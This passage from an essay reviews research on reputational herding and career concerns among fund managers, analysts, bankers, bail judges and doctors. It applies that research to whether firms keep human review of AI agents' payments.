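Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, kept two experts who decide in turn, but assumed that an expert is most valuable when they are the only smart one. If this extra value is large enough, the second expert always opposes the first. Otherwise, herding may result.

When Ben's trial contradicts Anna's, he does better to dissent if being the only able manager is worth more than about 2.5 times as much as being one of two. This uses the earlier figures and assumes that the market treats choices as honest. If he dissents in this case, the market will on average put the probability that he alone is able at 0.33 and the probability that both are able at zero. If he copies her, the averages are 0.19 and 0.37. For him to oppose Anna even when his trial agrees with hers, being the only able manager would have to be worth nearly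 11 times as much as being one of two.

Such rewards seem more likely for a fund manager or celebrated consultant, who can take on many clients after one famous success, than for a wholesaler's finance manager. The wholesale trade needs many finance managers, and a second able one doesn't make the first much less useful.

Yoon (2007), in *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games*, made the choice between copying and dissent easier to calculate by leaving ability out and paying people according to who was right. Each manager gets 1 if both are right and loses 1 if both are wrong. If only one is right, that manager gets R and the other loses L, where both numbers are greater than 1. When two equally reliable trials conflict, each option has an even chance of being correct. Copying then brings Ben an average of zero, and following his own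 trial brings him

(R − L) / 2

So he copies whenever the penalty for being wrong alone is larger than the reward for being right alone, however good the trials are. Yoon concludes that an employer who wants honest decisions should not stress the penalty more than the reward.

Too large a reward also causes trouble if information is poor. Suppose R is 4 and L is 2. If each trial is right 60% of the time, Ben follows his own trial. If each is right only 55% of the time, he does the opposite of what Anna did even when both trials agree, because they are both wrong often enough to make the lone bet attractive. Departing from peers to look able, even against one's own information, is called anti-herding.

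Yoon suggests that people with good reputations will tend to copy others because they have much to lose and little to gain, while people with poor reputations will tend to dissent. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with good reputations will tend to dissent. In Yoon's account, a good reputation makes a failure more damaging, whereas in the other it limits the damage. Yoon's account fits a well-regarded manager whose board would be shocked by a failure, and the other fits one whose board would say "anyone can be unlucky".

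Yoon also let the second manager decide whether to pay for information, and found that managers who pay for it act on it, since anyone who intended to ignore the result would save the money. This makes reputational herding harder to prove from company records, because the clearest proof would be a trial whose result the manager set aside. If trials are expensive, the managers who copy will not have run any. Their files will contain no contrary evidence, and investigators could easily mistake their copying for honest learning from peers.

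A manager's concern for reputation may also make written advice unreliable. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* models decision makers who, because of this concern, contradict public information and others' recommendations more than they should. Some refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the right outcome expect this behaviour and bias their recommendations to allow for it. An internal auditor's memo about removing the clerk may therefore show what the auditor thought would influence the manager rather than what the auditor believed.

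### Which choice is normal

Managers who want to avoid standing out may favour either automation or caution, depending on what other managers do. In Zwiebel's model, the safe choice is the method that most peers use. In Yoon's, it is whatever the first manager did, provided that being wrong alone harms a manager more than being right alone helps. A manager who avoids automation while it is rare in the trade may therefore adopt it for the same reason once most peers have.

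The board's beliefs can matter as much as the behaviour of peers. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a model by Brandenburger and Polak (1996) in which firms that know more than outsiders still choose the investment that outsiders consider more profitable. They also report Prendergast's (1993) finding that subordinates have an incentive to recommend what their superiors believe. A manager whose directors are convinced that every competitor will soon rely on AI could feel pressure to replace the clerk before any competitor does. If the directors are sceptical, the manager might keep the clerk long after the rest of the trade has automated the job.

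An example with invented numbers, which comes from none of these papers, shows how the pressure from peers could reverse. Suppose removing review is worth 1 to a manager over a five-year tenure, through bonuses and credit for the savings. Without review there is a 2% chance each year of a visible failure, or about 10% over the five years. The failure would come from a flaw in an AI system that the whole trade uses, so it would hit every firm that had removed review at the same moment. The manager's penalty is 20 for failing alone and 5 if all peers fail too, and it falls in a straight line between those points. If s is the share of peers that have removed review, then

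expected penalty = 0.10 × (20 − 15s) = 2 − 1.5s

A manager who would be the first to remove review expects to lose 2 to gain 1, and so keeps it. Removing it is worthwhile only when the expected penalty is below 1, which happens once s, the share of peers who have removed review, is above two thirds. A manager with 30 peers would therefore keep the clerk if 19 of them had removed theirs but drop the clerk if 21 had, even though the quality of the AI system and the clerk had not changed.

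Boards may also penalise managers for lagging behind. Suppose a manager who keeps the clerk faces a penalty of 0.5 in criticism if all peers have removed theirs, and proportionally less if fewer have. The manager then does better by removing the clerk once half the peers have done so. The threshold also falls if failures are rarer.

| Chance of failure per year | Approximate chance over five years | Threshold with no lag penalty | Threshold with a lag penalty of up to 0.5 | Threshold with a lag penalty of up to 1 |
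|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | 89% | 73% | 62% |
| 2% | 10% | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.5% | 7.5% | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| 1% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the risk of failure is 1% a year, even the first manager to remove review breaks even, so no manager needs peers to share the blame. Better AI systems could therefore start a rush to remove review without any change in what boards punish. Managers act on their estimate of the risk rather than the true risk, and estimates of rare failures are easy to get wrong. A firm has a 94% chance of going three years without a failure if the yearly risk is 2%, and a 97% chance if it is 1%, so a three-year record without failures barely helps a manager tell the two apart.

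Review is harder to restore than to keep. Once every peer has removed it, a manager without review expects a penalty of 0.10 × 5, or 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1. The five-year risk would have to exceed 20% before any manager wanted to restore review, or 30% with a lag penalty of 0.5. But no manager would have been the first to remove it at a risk above 5%. At risks between 5% and 20%, each manager therefore does what the others do, whether they have all kept review or all removed it. Because the firm's own gains and losses don't affect these choices, all the firms in a trade could keep review, or do without it, even when the opposite would serve them better.

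Managers of the first firms to move might value removal at more than 2 because a competitor is undercutting their firms on price. Those firms might also have one of Zwiebel's very strong or very weak managers, or a new manager who wants to look like a fast learner.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that failures happen together. If each firm had its own independent 2% risk, only about 2% of peers would fail in the same year as the manager, even if all of them had removed review. A board that compared results would set the penalty at 19.7, and the expected penalty would stay close to 2. Removing review would never be worthwhile without a lag penalty of about 1.

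Rajan (1994), as Hirshleifer and Teoh summarise it, gives some support to the idea that the penalty for failure is smaller when others are failing too. Banks in his model hide bad loans by keeping credit standards loose and not setting money aside for losses. When the whole economy is doing badly, even able bankers' loans go wrong, so observers are more tolerant of a bank that admits its losses. One bank's admission then prompts others. Rajan found evidence of this among New England banks in the 1990s, which delayed increasing their reserves and then did so suddenly and together. Those bankers were admitting old mistakes rather than adopting a new method, so their behaviour is most relevant to when a manager would bring the clerk back.

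## Analysts, fund managers and mortgage bankers: who lost their jobs

Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts that a manager who is wrong alone loses more than one who is wrong along with peers. Finance is the best place to test this because the choices, results and later jobs of analysts, fund managers and bankers are on record, unlike those of a company's finance manager who drops an approval step.

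### The price of standing out

Securities analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, which anyone can compare with the consensus (the average of other analysts' forecasts) and later with the actual earnings. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy.

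Suppose the consensus forecast is that a company will earn $1.00 a share, and it then earns $1.10. One novice analyst forecast $1.00 and another forecast $1.20. Both were wrong by ten cents, so an employer who cared only about accuracy would treat them alike. According to these results, the novice who forecast $1.20 was more likely to lose their job.

Disagreeing with the consensus didn't always hurt an analyst's career, though. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job than equally accurate colleagues. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had underwritten (helped to sell), optimism mattered more and accuracy less. Optimistic forecasts help to sell shares, so these firms may simply have rewarded analysts who were good for business.

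The most detailed figures are for fund managers. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 people who each had sole charge of a US share fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he or she lost the fund within the year and then either disappeared from the fund database or reappeared managing less money. This happened in 15.5% of the 1,320 yearly observations. Some of these managers must have left by choice, so the measure is less precise.

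A return ten percentage points below average raised the chance of termination by about 7 points for a manager aged 44, the average age, and by about 14 points for a manager aged 34. Among managers under 45, each point below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, but each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. A bet equally likely to gain or lose five points would therefore have raised a young manager's chance of termination by about 3.5 points on average, even if the employer had no objection to the bet.

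Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether employers objected to unusual bets. They measured how far each fund differed from the average fund of its type in its industry mix, its fund-specific risk, and its exposure to the overall market. The table gives the change in the chance of termination, in percentage points, when a fund was one standard deviation more unusual, with its return held constant.

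| How the fund differed | Aged 35, trailed the market | Aged 35, beat the market | Aged 45, trailed the market | Aged 45, beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Risk specific to the fund | +5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| Exposure to the market | +3.2 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.9 |

Only the 4.5, the 5.5 and the 2.7 are statistically significant, and all three are for managers who trailed the market. This is good evidence that employers punished unconventional failure more than conventional failure, especially among young managers. The results count against Keynes's stronger claim that conventional failure is better for a reputation than unconventional success. Unconventional success added at most 2 points to a young manager's risk of losing the job, and that estimate could easily be due to chance, whereas a return ten points below average added about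 14.

The employers may have had reasons unrelated to a manager's ability. A company that sells a growth fund has promised a certain style of investment, and customers may be annoyed if the manager buys something else. Chevalier and Ellison mention Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. He bet heavily on technology shares in 1995, when Magellan beat 80% of growth funds, then moved into cash and bonds in 1996 and trailed the market by six percentage points. The press criticised both decisions before he left.

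Fund companies also gain commercially from dismissing managers. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that replacing a manager after poor returns may halve the money investors withdraw because of those returns. A wholesaler's customers are unlikely to know or care whether a clerk approves its payments to suppliers, so its board has less reason to sack a finance manager to reassure customers.

### Whether the young copy because of it

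Younger fund managers held more ordinary portfolios. Chevalier and Ellison found that a manager ten years younger than average was 11% or 12% closer to the typical fund on each of the three measures. In a 1998 working paper, Hong and colleagues reported that younger analysts also stayed closer to the consensus than older ones and tended to publish later, when they could see more of the other forecasts.

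Prendergast and Stole predicted the opposite, that newcomers would exaggerate what they know. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that the model doesn't fit this industry. It assumes that young managers already know how good their information is, but young fund managers are probably still finding out. A finance manager who joins a wholesaler after 20 years elsewhere may know how good their information is, and so behave as Prendergast and Stole predicted.

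A simpler explanation is that young people know less. Anyone who is unsure of their own estimate should give more weight to other people's, even if their job is safe. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Clement and Tse connect this with theories of career concerns and ability. But an experienced analyst who covers one industry is also likely to have better information than a novice who covers five, and so has good reason to disagree with the consensus more often.

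In *Who Herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati used a test that avoids this problem. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst privately expects $1.10. An analyst who herds will publish a lower figure, such as $1.05, and one who anti-herds a higher one, such as $1.15. Researchers can't see the $1.10, but they can see the earnings, which should turn out above $1.10 about as often as below it. So earnings will beat above-consensus forecasts more than half the time if analysts herd, and fall short of them more than half the time if analysts anti-herd. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd.

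This is hard to reconcile with the idea that analysts in general suppress what they know. It doesn't refute the finding about novices, because Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, and novices may just exaggerate less. If so, the fear of dismissal may have made novices' forecasts more honest, and their closeness to the consensus, which looks like herding, would be an improvement.

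The best test of motive would change an analyst's reputation without changing their information. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* comes close by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among the runners-up from the change among the winners. In an invented example, if winners' forecasts moved from 5 to 8 cents away from the consensus after the award, and runners-up's forecasts moved from 5 to 6 cents, the method would attribute 2 cents to the award. The real comparison also indicated that a high reputation reduces herding.

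We would expect this if analysts copy to protect themselves, because an award makes one bad forecast less damaging. It also counts against Yoon, who expected the opposite. However, prize-winning analysts may be able to reach company executives more easily, and better information would also make them bolder.

### Corporate bankers whose loans went bad

Bankers who lend to large companies make fewer and bigger decisions than analysts do, and a failure can take years to appear. In *Credit and Punishment*, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017) took bankers' names from the signature pages of loan agreements that companies filed with the US securities regulator, and their job histories from an online networking service. Their sample covers 1,436 bankers at 101 banks between 1994 and 2014.

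In a typical year, about 5% of the bankers left their bank. The chance rose by nearly half, to roughly 7.5%, after a borrower defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating cut. To check whether these bankers were just more reckless, Gao and colleagues compared them with bankers who had recently joined at least one of the same loans but had suffered no such event. The bankers with bad loans were still more likely to leave. Those who left were also more likely to take a lower position at their next employer, which suggests that most hadn't left by choice.

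In this market several banks usually lend to a company together, so a default hits bankers at more than one bank. One or more banks, called lead arrangers, negotiate the terms, and the others participate. The increase in departures was larger for bankers at lead arrangers. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the manager who decides first also loses more reputation after a joint failure than the one who copies. But bankers at lead arrangers do more of the checking of the borrower, so their banks may have had better grounds for blaming them.

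Banks also seem to have considered the conditions a banker had set for the loan. Bankers who had imposed strict conditions often kept their jobs after the loan failed, while those who had agreed to loose ones were more likely to lose theirs. In the final 2020 version, Gao and colleagues again report a larger effect where losses were severe or terms were loose. The 2017 draft adds that directors and bankers with more than ten years at the bank were less likely to lose their jobs. Bankers who lent unusually large amounts were more likely to be promoted, so banks encouraged bankers to lend more while also punishing them for bad loans.

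Mark Carey, who discussed the paper at a bank research conference, offered another explanation in *Compensation and Risk* (2017). He pointed out that bad corporate loans in the paper's sample cluster in 2000–02 and 2008–10. Banks with riskier loans would have had more defaults in those years and more pressure to cut costs, so bankers could have lost their jobs in general cuts that had little to do with their own loans. Gao and colleagues found the same result outside recessions, which weakens this explanation, although a bank can also get into trouble in a good year. Carey would have preferred to compare bankers only with others at the same bank in the same year.

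Gao and colleagues found that defaults associated with falls in local house prices, which no banker caused, also affected departures. If the result is right, banks did not fully excuse their staff for a shared misfortune, but Carey found this test unconvincing.

### Mortgage bankers after 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors a claim on the repayments. Many of these residential mortgage-backed securities lost heavily, and many were backed by loans with false paperwork. Every large bank in the business was involved, so this is the clearest case in finance of people failing together.

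Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Do labor markets discipline?*, compared bankers who had worked on mortgage securities with similar employees of the same banks who had not. Senior mortgage-securities bankers were about as likely as their colleagues to keep their jobs, win promotion or find work elsewhere. This was true even of bankers who had signed deals that had heavy losses, had high rates of misreporting or led to lawsuits.

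Carey also discussed an earlier version of this paper, which he described as having a core sample of around 300 people who had signed documents for the securities regulator, or about 15 at each of the top 20 banks in the market. The comparison groups were investment bankers and people who worked on securities backed by other kinds of loan. Junior mortgage staff were somewhat less likely than their counterparts to still have a job. Carey found the paper persuasive overall.

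Griffin and colleagues can rule out mass firings, but their sample is too small to rule out a mild penalty. If half of 300 signers had kept their jobs, chance alone could have moved that share by nearly 6 percentage points in either direction. Gao and colleagues found an increase of only about 2.5 points a year among corporate bankers.

Shared blame, the obvious explanation, doesn't explain why the signers of the worst deals did as well as everyone else. When every bank has sold bad mortgage securities, an employer learns little about a banker from the fact that he or she sold some, but can still learn from how much the deals lost. Suppose the average deal lost 20% of its value and one banker's deals lost 35%. An employer who excused the loss that everyone suffered could still ask about the other 15 points. The employers in this study apparently didn't, so they weren't using relative performance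 evaluation.

Another possibility is that the banks kept these bankers to protect themselves in court. Dismissing someone who signed a disputed deal could look like an admission of guilt, and a dismissed employee might testify for the other side. Griffin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their findings, because other employers had no lawsuit to defend and yet seem to have been just as willing to hire these bankers.

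Timing might also matter. According to Carey, the earlier version measured careers in 2011, when many of the lawsuits still had years to run. Griffin and colleagues, however, consider both delayed punishment and small fines unlikely explanations. Goizueta Business School's *Did post-crisis discipline work in mortgage industry?* (2017), a short notice from Maturana's university, describes the penalties as record-breaking. Carey notes that a bank's penalties had no relation to whether its mortgage bankers stayed employed.

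Griffin and colleagues instead favour the explanation that senior management had implicitly approved of the mortgage business. Executives who had encouraged these deals would have found it awkward to punish the people who signed them. Bankers would then have shared the blame with their superiors rather than with peers at other banks, so a bank might have been just as lenient if no other bank had made such deals.

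In slides titled *External Punishment in Finance*, Hamdi, Kalda and Pal compare finance workers who lost their jobs over misconduct with others who were laid off through no fault of their own. They conclude that certain firms prefer people with traits associated with misconduct and pay them more. If the mortgage bankers were good at aggressive selling, a rival bank might have wanted to hire them for it.

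Another problem is that the sample may leave out some of those who suffered most. Carey assumed that the job histories came from social media, and he pointed out that people whom regulators had banned from finance would be less likely to appear there.

The comparison group also limits the result. Investment bankers and people who worked on other securities also struggled between 2008 and 2010. Griffin and colleagues show that mortgage bankers did no worse than these groups, but all of them may have done much worse than they would have without the crisis. To find out whether bankers' careers suffer less when they fail together, we'd also want to know what happened to bankers who sold equally bad securities in a year when nobody else did.

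The corporate bankers are an imperfect comparison for the mortgage bankers. They worked in the same industry at around the same time and did suffer for their failures, but the two groups differ in more than the number of people who failed alongside them. A bank that has kept its share of a corporate loan loses its own money when the loan goes bad, whereas much of the loss on a bad mortgage security falls on the investors who bought it. Banks may be harder on employees who lose the bank's money than on those who lose other people's.

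In the University of Texas at Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020), Griffin says that courts convicted more than 1,700 bankers after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when large numbers of American savings institutions failed. Only one US investment banker went to prison over the mortgage securities. The difference is enormous, though the figures aren't directly comparable, because not everyone convicted goes to prison and the first figure covers many kinds of banker. Both crises were failures of a whole industry, but having many peers who made the same mistake did not protect the bankers of the 1980s from prosecution.

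### Chief executives in a bad year for their industry

Chief executives should benefit most from shared blame, because a board can easily compare the company's results with its competitors'. If boards fully discounted an industry's bad luck, as relative performance evaluation requires, chief executives would be no more likely to lose their jobs in a bad year for the industry than in a good one.

Jenter and Kanaan tested this in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), using 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that boards dismissed chief executives more often when the whole industry did badly. The probability of a forced departure doubled when industry performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th.

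This shows that boards don't excuse all of a shared loss, but they may still excuse part of it. Suppose a board judges a chief executive by

blame = own loss + w × shared loss

where the own loss is the part that competitors escaped, and w is the weight that the board gives to the part they suffered as well. Full relative performance evaluation means that w is 0. If w is 1, the board ignores competitors altogether. Take a company that loses 8 million, and let w be 0.5. If its competitors lost nothing, the blame is 8. If they lost 7 million each, it is 1 + 0.5 × 7, or 4.5. Failing in company is then much better than failing alone, even though every chief executive in the industry is in more danger than in a normal year.

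So Jenter and Kanaan's finding is compatible with some shared blame, but it means that a manager who counts on peers for protection should expect only partial protection. The higher risk of dismissal in bad years is not necessarily a mistake by the board. A crisis can expose weak leaders who looked competent while the industry was growing, or call for someone with different skills.

There is a small parallel in Chevalier and Ellison's data on fund managers, who were terminated most often in 1994, the worst of the three years for the industry. This held after adjusting for each fund's performance against the market, but the differences between years were not statistically significant in the basic estimate. Chevalier and Ellison mention a fund company that laid off two managers early in 1995 and gave their funds to colleagues. Analysts told the *New York Times* that fund companies were probably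 cutting costs because less money was coming in. An employer in this position needs fewer people and may not blame those it lays off.

### Applying this to rare failures

Analysts learn every quarter whether they were right, and fund managers see their returns every month. But at the 2% yearly risk in the earlier example, most finance managers who let an AI agent make payments without approval would never have a serious failure while in the job.

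This makes it very hard to measure the penalty for AI failures in the same way. Suppose a failure raised a manager's chance of leaving from 5% to 7.5% a year, as a bad loan did for corporate bankers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need the careers of almost 900 managers who had suffered a failure, even with an unlimited number of other managers for comparison. At a failure rate of 2% a year, it would take more than 40,000 manager-years to produce that many failures. Comparing managers who failed alone with those who failed alongside peers would take many more manager-years.

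A fund company can judge a manager on three years of returns and give less weight to whether the portfolio was unusual. A wholesaler's board has no such series of results, so it may put more weight on whether dropping the clerk was a normal decision. Conventional choices would then be more valuable to the wholesaler's managers than to fund managers, provided that the board can find out what competing wholesalers do.

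Corporate lending is probably the closest match, because defaults are uncommon and costly, and the bank can trace each one to a decision a particular person signed. Strict loan terms gave bankers some protection. A finance manager could get similar protection by capping the payments the agent can make alone, or by having the clerk check a sample of them. A board can assess these precautions after a single failure, without knowing anything about other companies.

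The mortgage bankers' experience is relevant where the directors themselves pushed for automation. The directors would then find it hard to dismiss the finance manager for carrying it out, even if no other wholesaler had tried it.

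## Bail judges, doctors and industry custom: when following protects the follower

People who fear blame can follow an official recommendation or their profession's usual practice, as well as individual peers. Some of the best measurements of this come from bail judges, because court records show which cases carried a recommendation and what the judge decided.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

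When the police arrested someone in Kentucky, a court officer interviewed the defendant, added up a risk score from a checklist and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The score ran from 0 to 24 and predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date or face another arrest. Judges heard only the risk level, which was low for scores up to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

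In June 2011, a state law began to recommend release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The risk scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. It covers about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail, which required no money, in about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges who were hearing the level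 for the first time.

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants with scores of 13 and 14, who were nearly equally risky but fell on either side of the line between "moderate" and "high". After the law, those with a 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of this gap came from the labels themselves, and part from defendants with a 14 more often having an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so her first estimate of the recommendation's effect is the remaining 6.2 points. That is an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with a 14 who got lenient bail.

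She then estimated how often judges had ignored the risk level before the law. At the line between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges used the level in about 80% of cases before the law. Wider use of the levels could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves 4.6 points, or an increase of about 30% in lenient decisions. Albright concludes that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*, a magazine article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that her September 2024 draft put the increase at 50%.

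The recommendation also affected decisions where judges could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level. Among defendants accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

### Whether the judges wanted cover

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly to the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody will ever know. The manager who keeps an unnecessary clerk is in the same position, as the models of caution described earlier predict. In her model, a judge grants lenient bail if

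chance of misconduct × blame for it < chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose a judge counts the blame for a released defendant's crime as 10 and the drawback of detaining someone as 2, and half of the defendants required to post money bail can't. Requiring money then has an average drawback of 1, so the judge releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 10%. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 6, because the judge can point to the legislature, the limit rises to about 17%, and the judge releases more people without having learned anything new about them.

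Most judges were already using the risk levels, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if it only conveyed a prediction. The rise in lenient bail suggests that it did more. This doesn't show that judges were avoiding blame, because Albright did not measure that. They may have thought it right to do what the legislature wanted, taken the recommendation as a sign of how much risk the public would accept, or followed it to save the effort of giving a reason for an override on a call that lasted a few minutes.

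Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City often said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, a prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Albright also cites Hausman, who found that releases from US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. The predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain all of the fall.

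If Albright is right, the legislature protected judges from blame, rather than the example of other judges. The mortgage bankers may have had similar protection from senior managers who approved of their business. A board could do the same with a policy that payments below a certain amount need no approval. After a bad payment, a finance manager who had followed the policy could cite it, even if no other wholesaler had dropped its clerks. Such a policy is one way to get someone in a trade to automate first, since it provides the protection that first movers lack in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

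The comparison has limits. A Kentucky judge made the same kind of decision many times and received a new recommendation each time. A finance manager decides about the clerk once, and may have helped write the policy later used as an excuse.

### Judges before an election

Greater scrutiny can also make decision makers more cautious. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detention seems to have done little for public safety.

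The timing is good evidence of motive, because an approaching election increases what a judge can lose from one bad release without making defendants more dangerous. The judges changed their behaviour when they personally had more at stake and changed it back afterwards. We would look for the same pattern in managers.

It is less clear whether the judges wanted the algorithm's cover or wanted to look tough, because detaining a high-risk defendant achieves both. Recommendations to release would separate the two motives, because before an election a judge who wanted cover should follow them more often and one who wanted to look tough should follow them less. Albright mentions other work by the same three economists that fits the second motive. It found that judges became harsher after the police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

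Following an algorithm for selfish reasons can still lead to better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

For a finance manager, the equivalent of an election might be having an employment contract renewed. If career concerns produce caution, managers should be less willing to drop an approval step in the months before a renewal than in the months after. Researchers could check this by comparing contract dates with the dates of changes to payment procedures, if companies were willing to share them.

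### Looking too dependent on AI

Judges can use a recommendation as an excuse, but people whose employers pay for their judgement may look bad if they rely on one. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelancers to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. A human resources evaluator would help choose the 30% of workers to be invited back at double the pay.

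For one randomly chosen group, the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy. For another, the evaluator also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the evaluator would see, and that the evaluator was told to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and the workers didn't become more selective about when to switch.

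Almog also let workers choose which of their qualities a public review would emphasise. When the review would reveal their use of AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They apparently feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of themselves. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong record didn't restore their use of AI.

The fear had some basis. Almog later asked workers to rate one another, with pay that depended only on a partner's accuracy. They marked a partner down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. But the workers seem to have overreacted to this penalty. In every 100 images, those whose switching was visible made about 4.3 fewer switches and got 2.7 more answers wrong, or about 0.6 more wrong answers for each switch they avoided. Their colleagues penalized a switch only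 a little over a third as much as a wrong answer. If the evaluators had similar standards, the workers would have made a better impression by using the AI more.

This is stronger evidence about career concerns than the bail studies provide, because workers were randomly assigned to have their reliance on AI visible or not. The workers gave up accuracy to look more able, like the decision makers in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* who contradict advice too often. However, the stakes were small, and no worker could cause a disaster.

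Some professionals describe similar worries in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 16 people in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector. One legal professional said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. A public sector participant said an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a person's, because someone can at least say that a colleague wasn't careful enough. If a board thinks this way, a finance manager whose AI agent makes a bad payment will have a worse excuse than one whose clerk makes the same mistake.

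### Custom as a defence

Courts have long held that following industry custom does not necessarily excuse a company when its carelessness harms somebody else. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges along the US east coast when two of the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. The tugs' owner argued, among other things, that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

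In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Industry custom, meaning what most firms in a trade do, is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it.

The facts were less favourable to the owner than this reasoning suggests, because the owner had not shown that the trade had a settled practice of doing without radios. The trial judge had found that almost all coastal tugs carried them, and Hand thought that no custom had formed either way.

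Hand later reduced the question of care to a comparison of costs in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A firm is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Suppose an AI agent prints safety labels for a wholesaler of cleaning products, and paying a person to check them costs 40,000 a year. Without the check, there is a 2% chance per year of a wrong label that does 3 million of harm to customers. The check would prevent 60,000 of harm a year on average, so a wholesaler that dropped it would be careless even if every competitor had done the same. If the check cost 80,000, dropping it would be reasonable by this test, even if no competitor had done so.

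The same reasoning could count against firms that are slow to automate, because the tugs' owner had failed to adopt a new device. If AI became much better than people at catching wrong labels, a firm that still relied only on people might be in the same position.

These cases decide what a company owes, whereas a manager's career concerns depend on what happens to the manager. An employer usually pays for harm its employees carelessly cause at work. Having followed the trade's custom may therefore help a manager whose board is considering dismissal, even though a court would not accept it as a complete defence for the company.

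Custom has traditionally carried more weight in medicine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that a doctor had to show the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, which expert witnesses described to the jury. A doctor who did what most doctors did was therefore fairly safe. Some US states have since moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in the United States and Germany.

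### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Medical AI can recommend a treatment that most doctors wouldn't choose, so a doctor may have to go against either custom or the AI. Legal scholars had warned that the law's preference for standard care would discourage doctors from following such advice. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 by asking US adults to judge an invented case.

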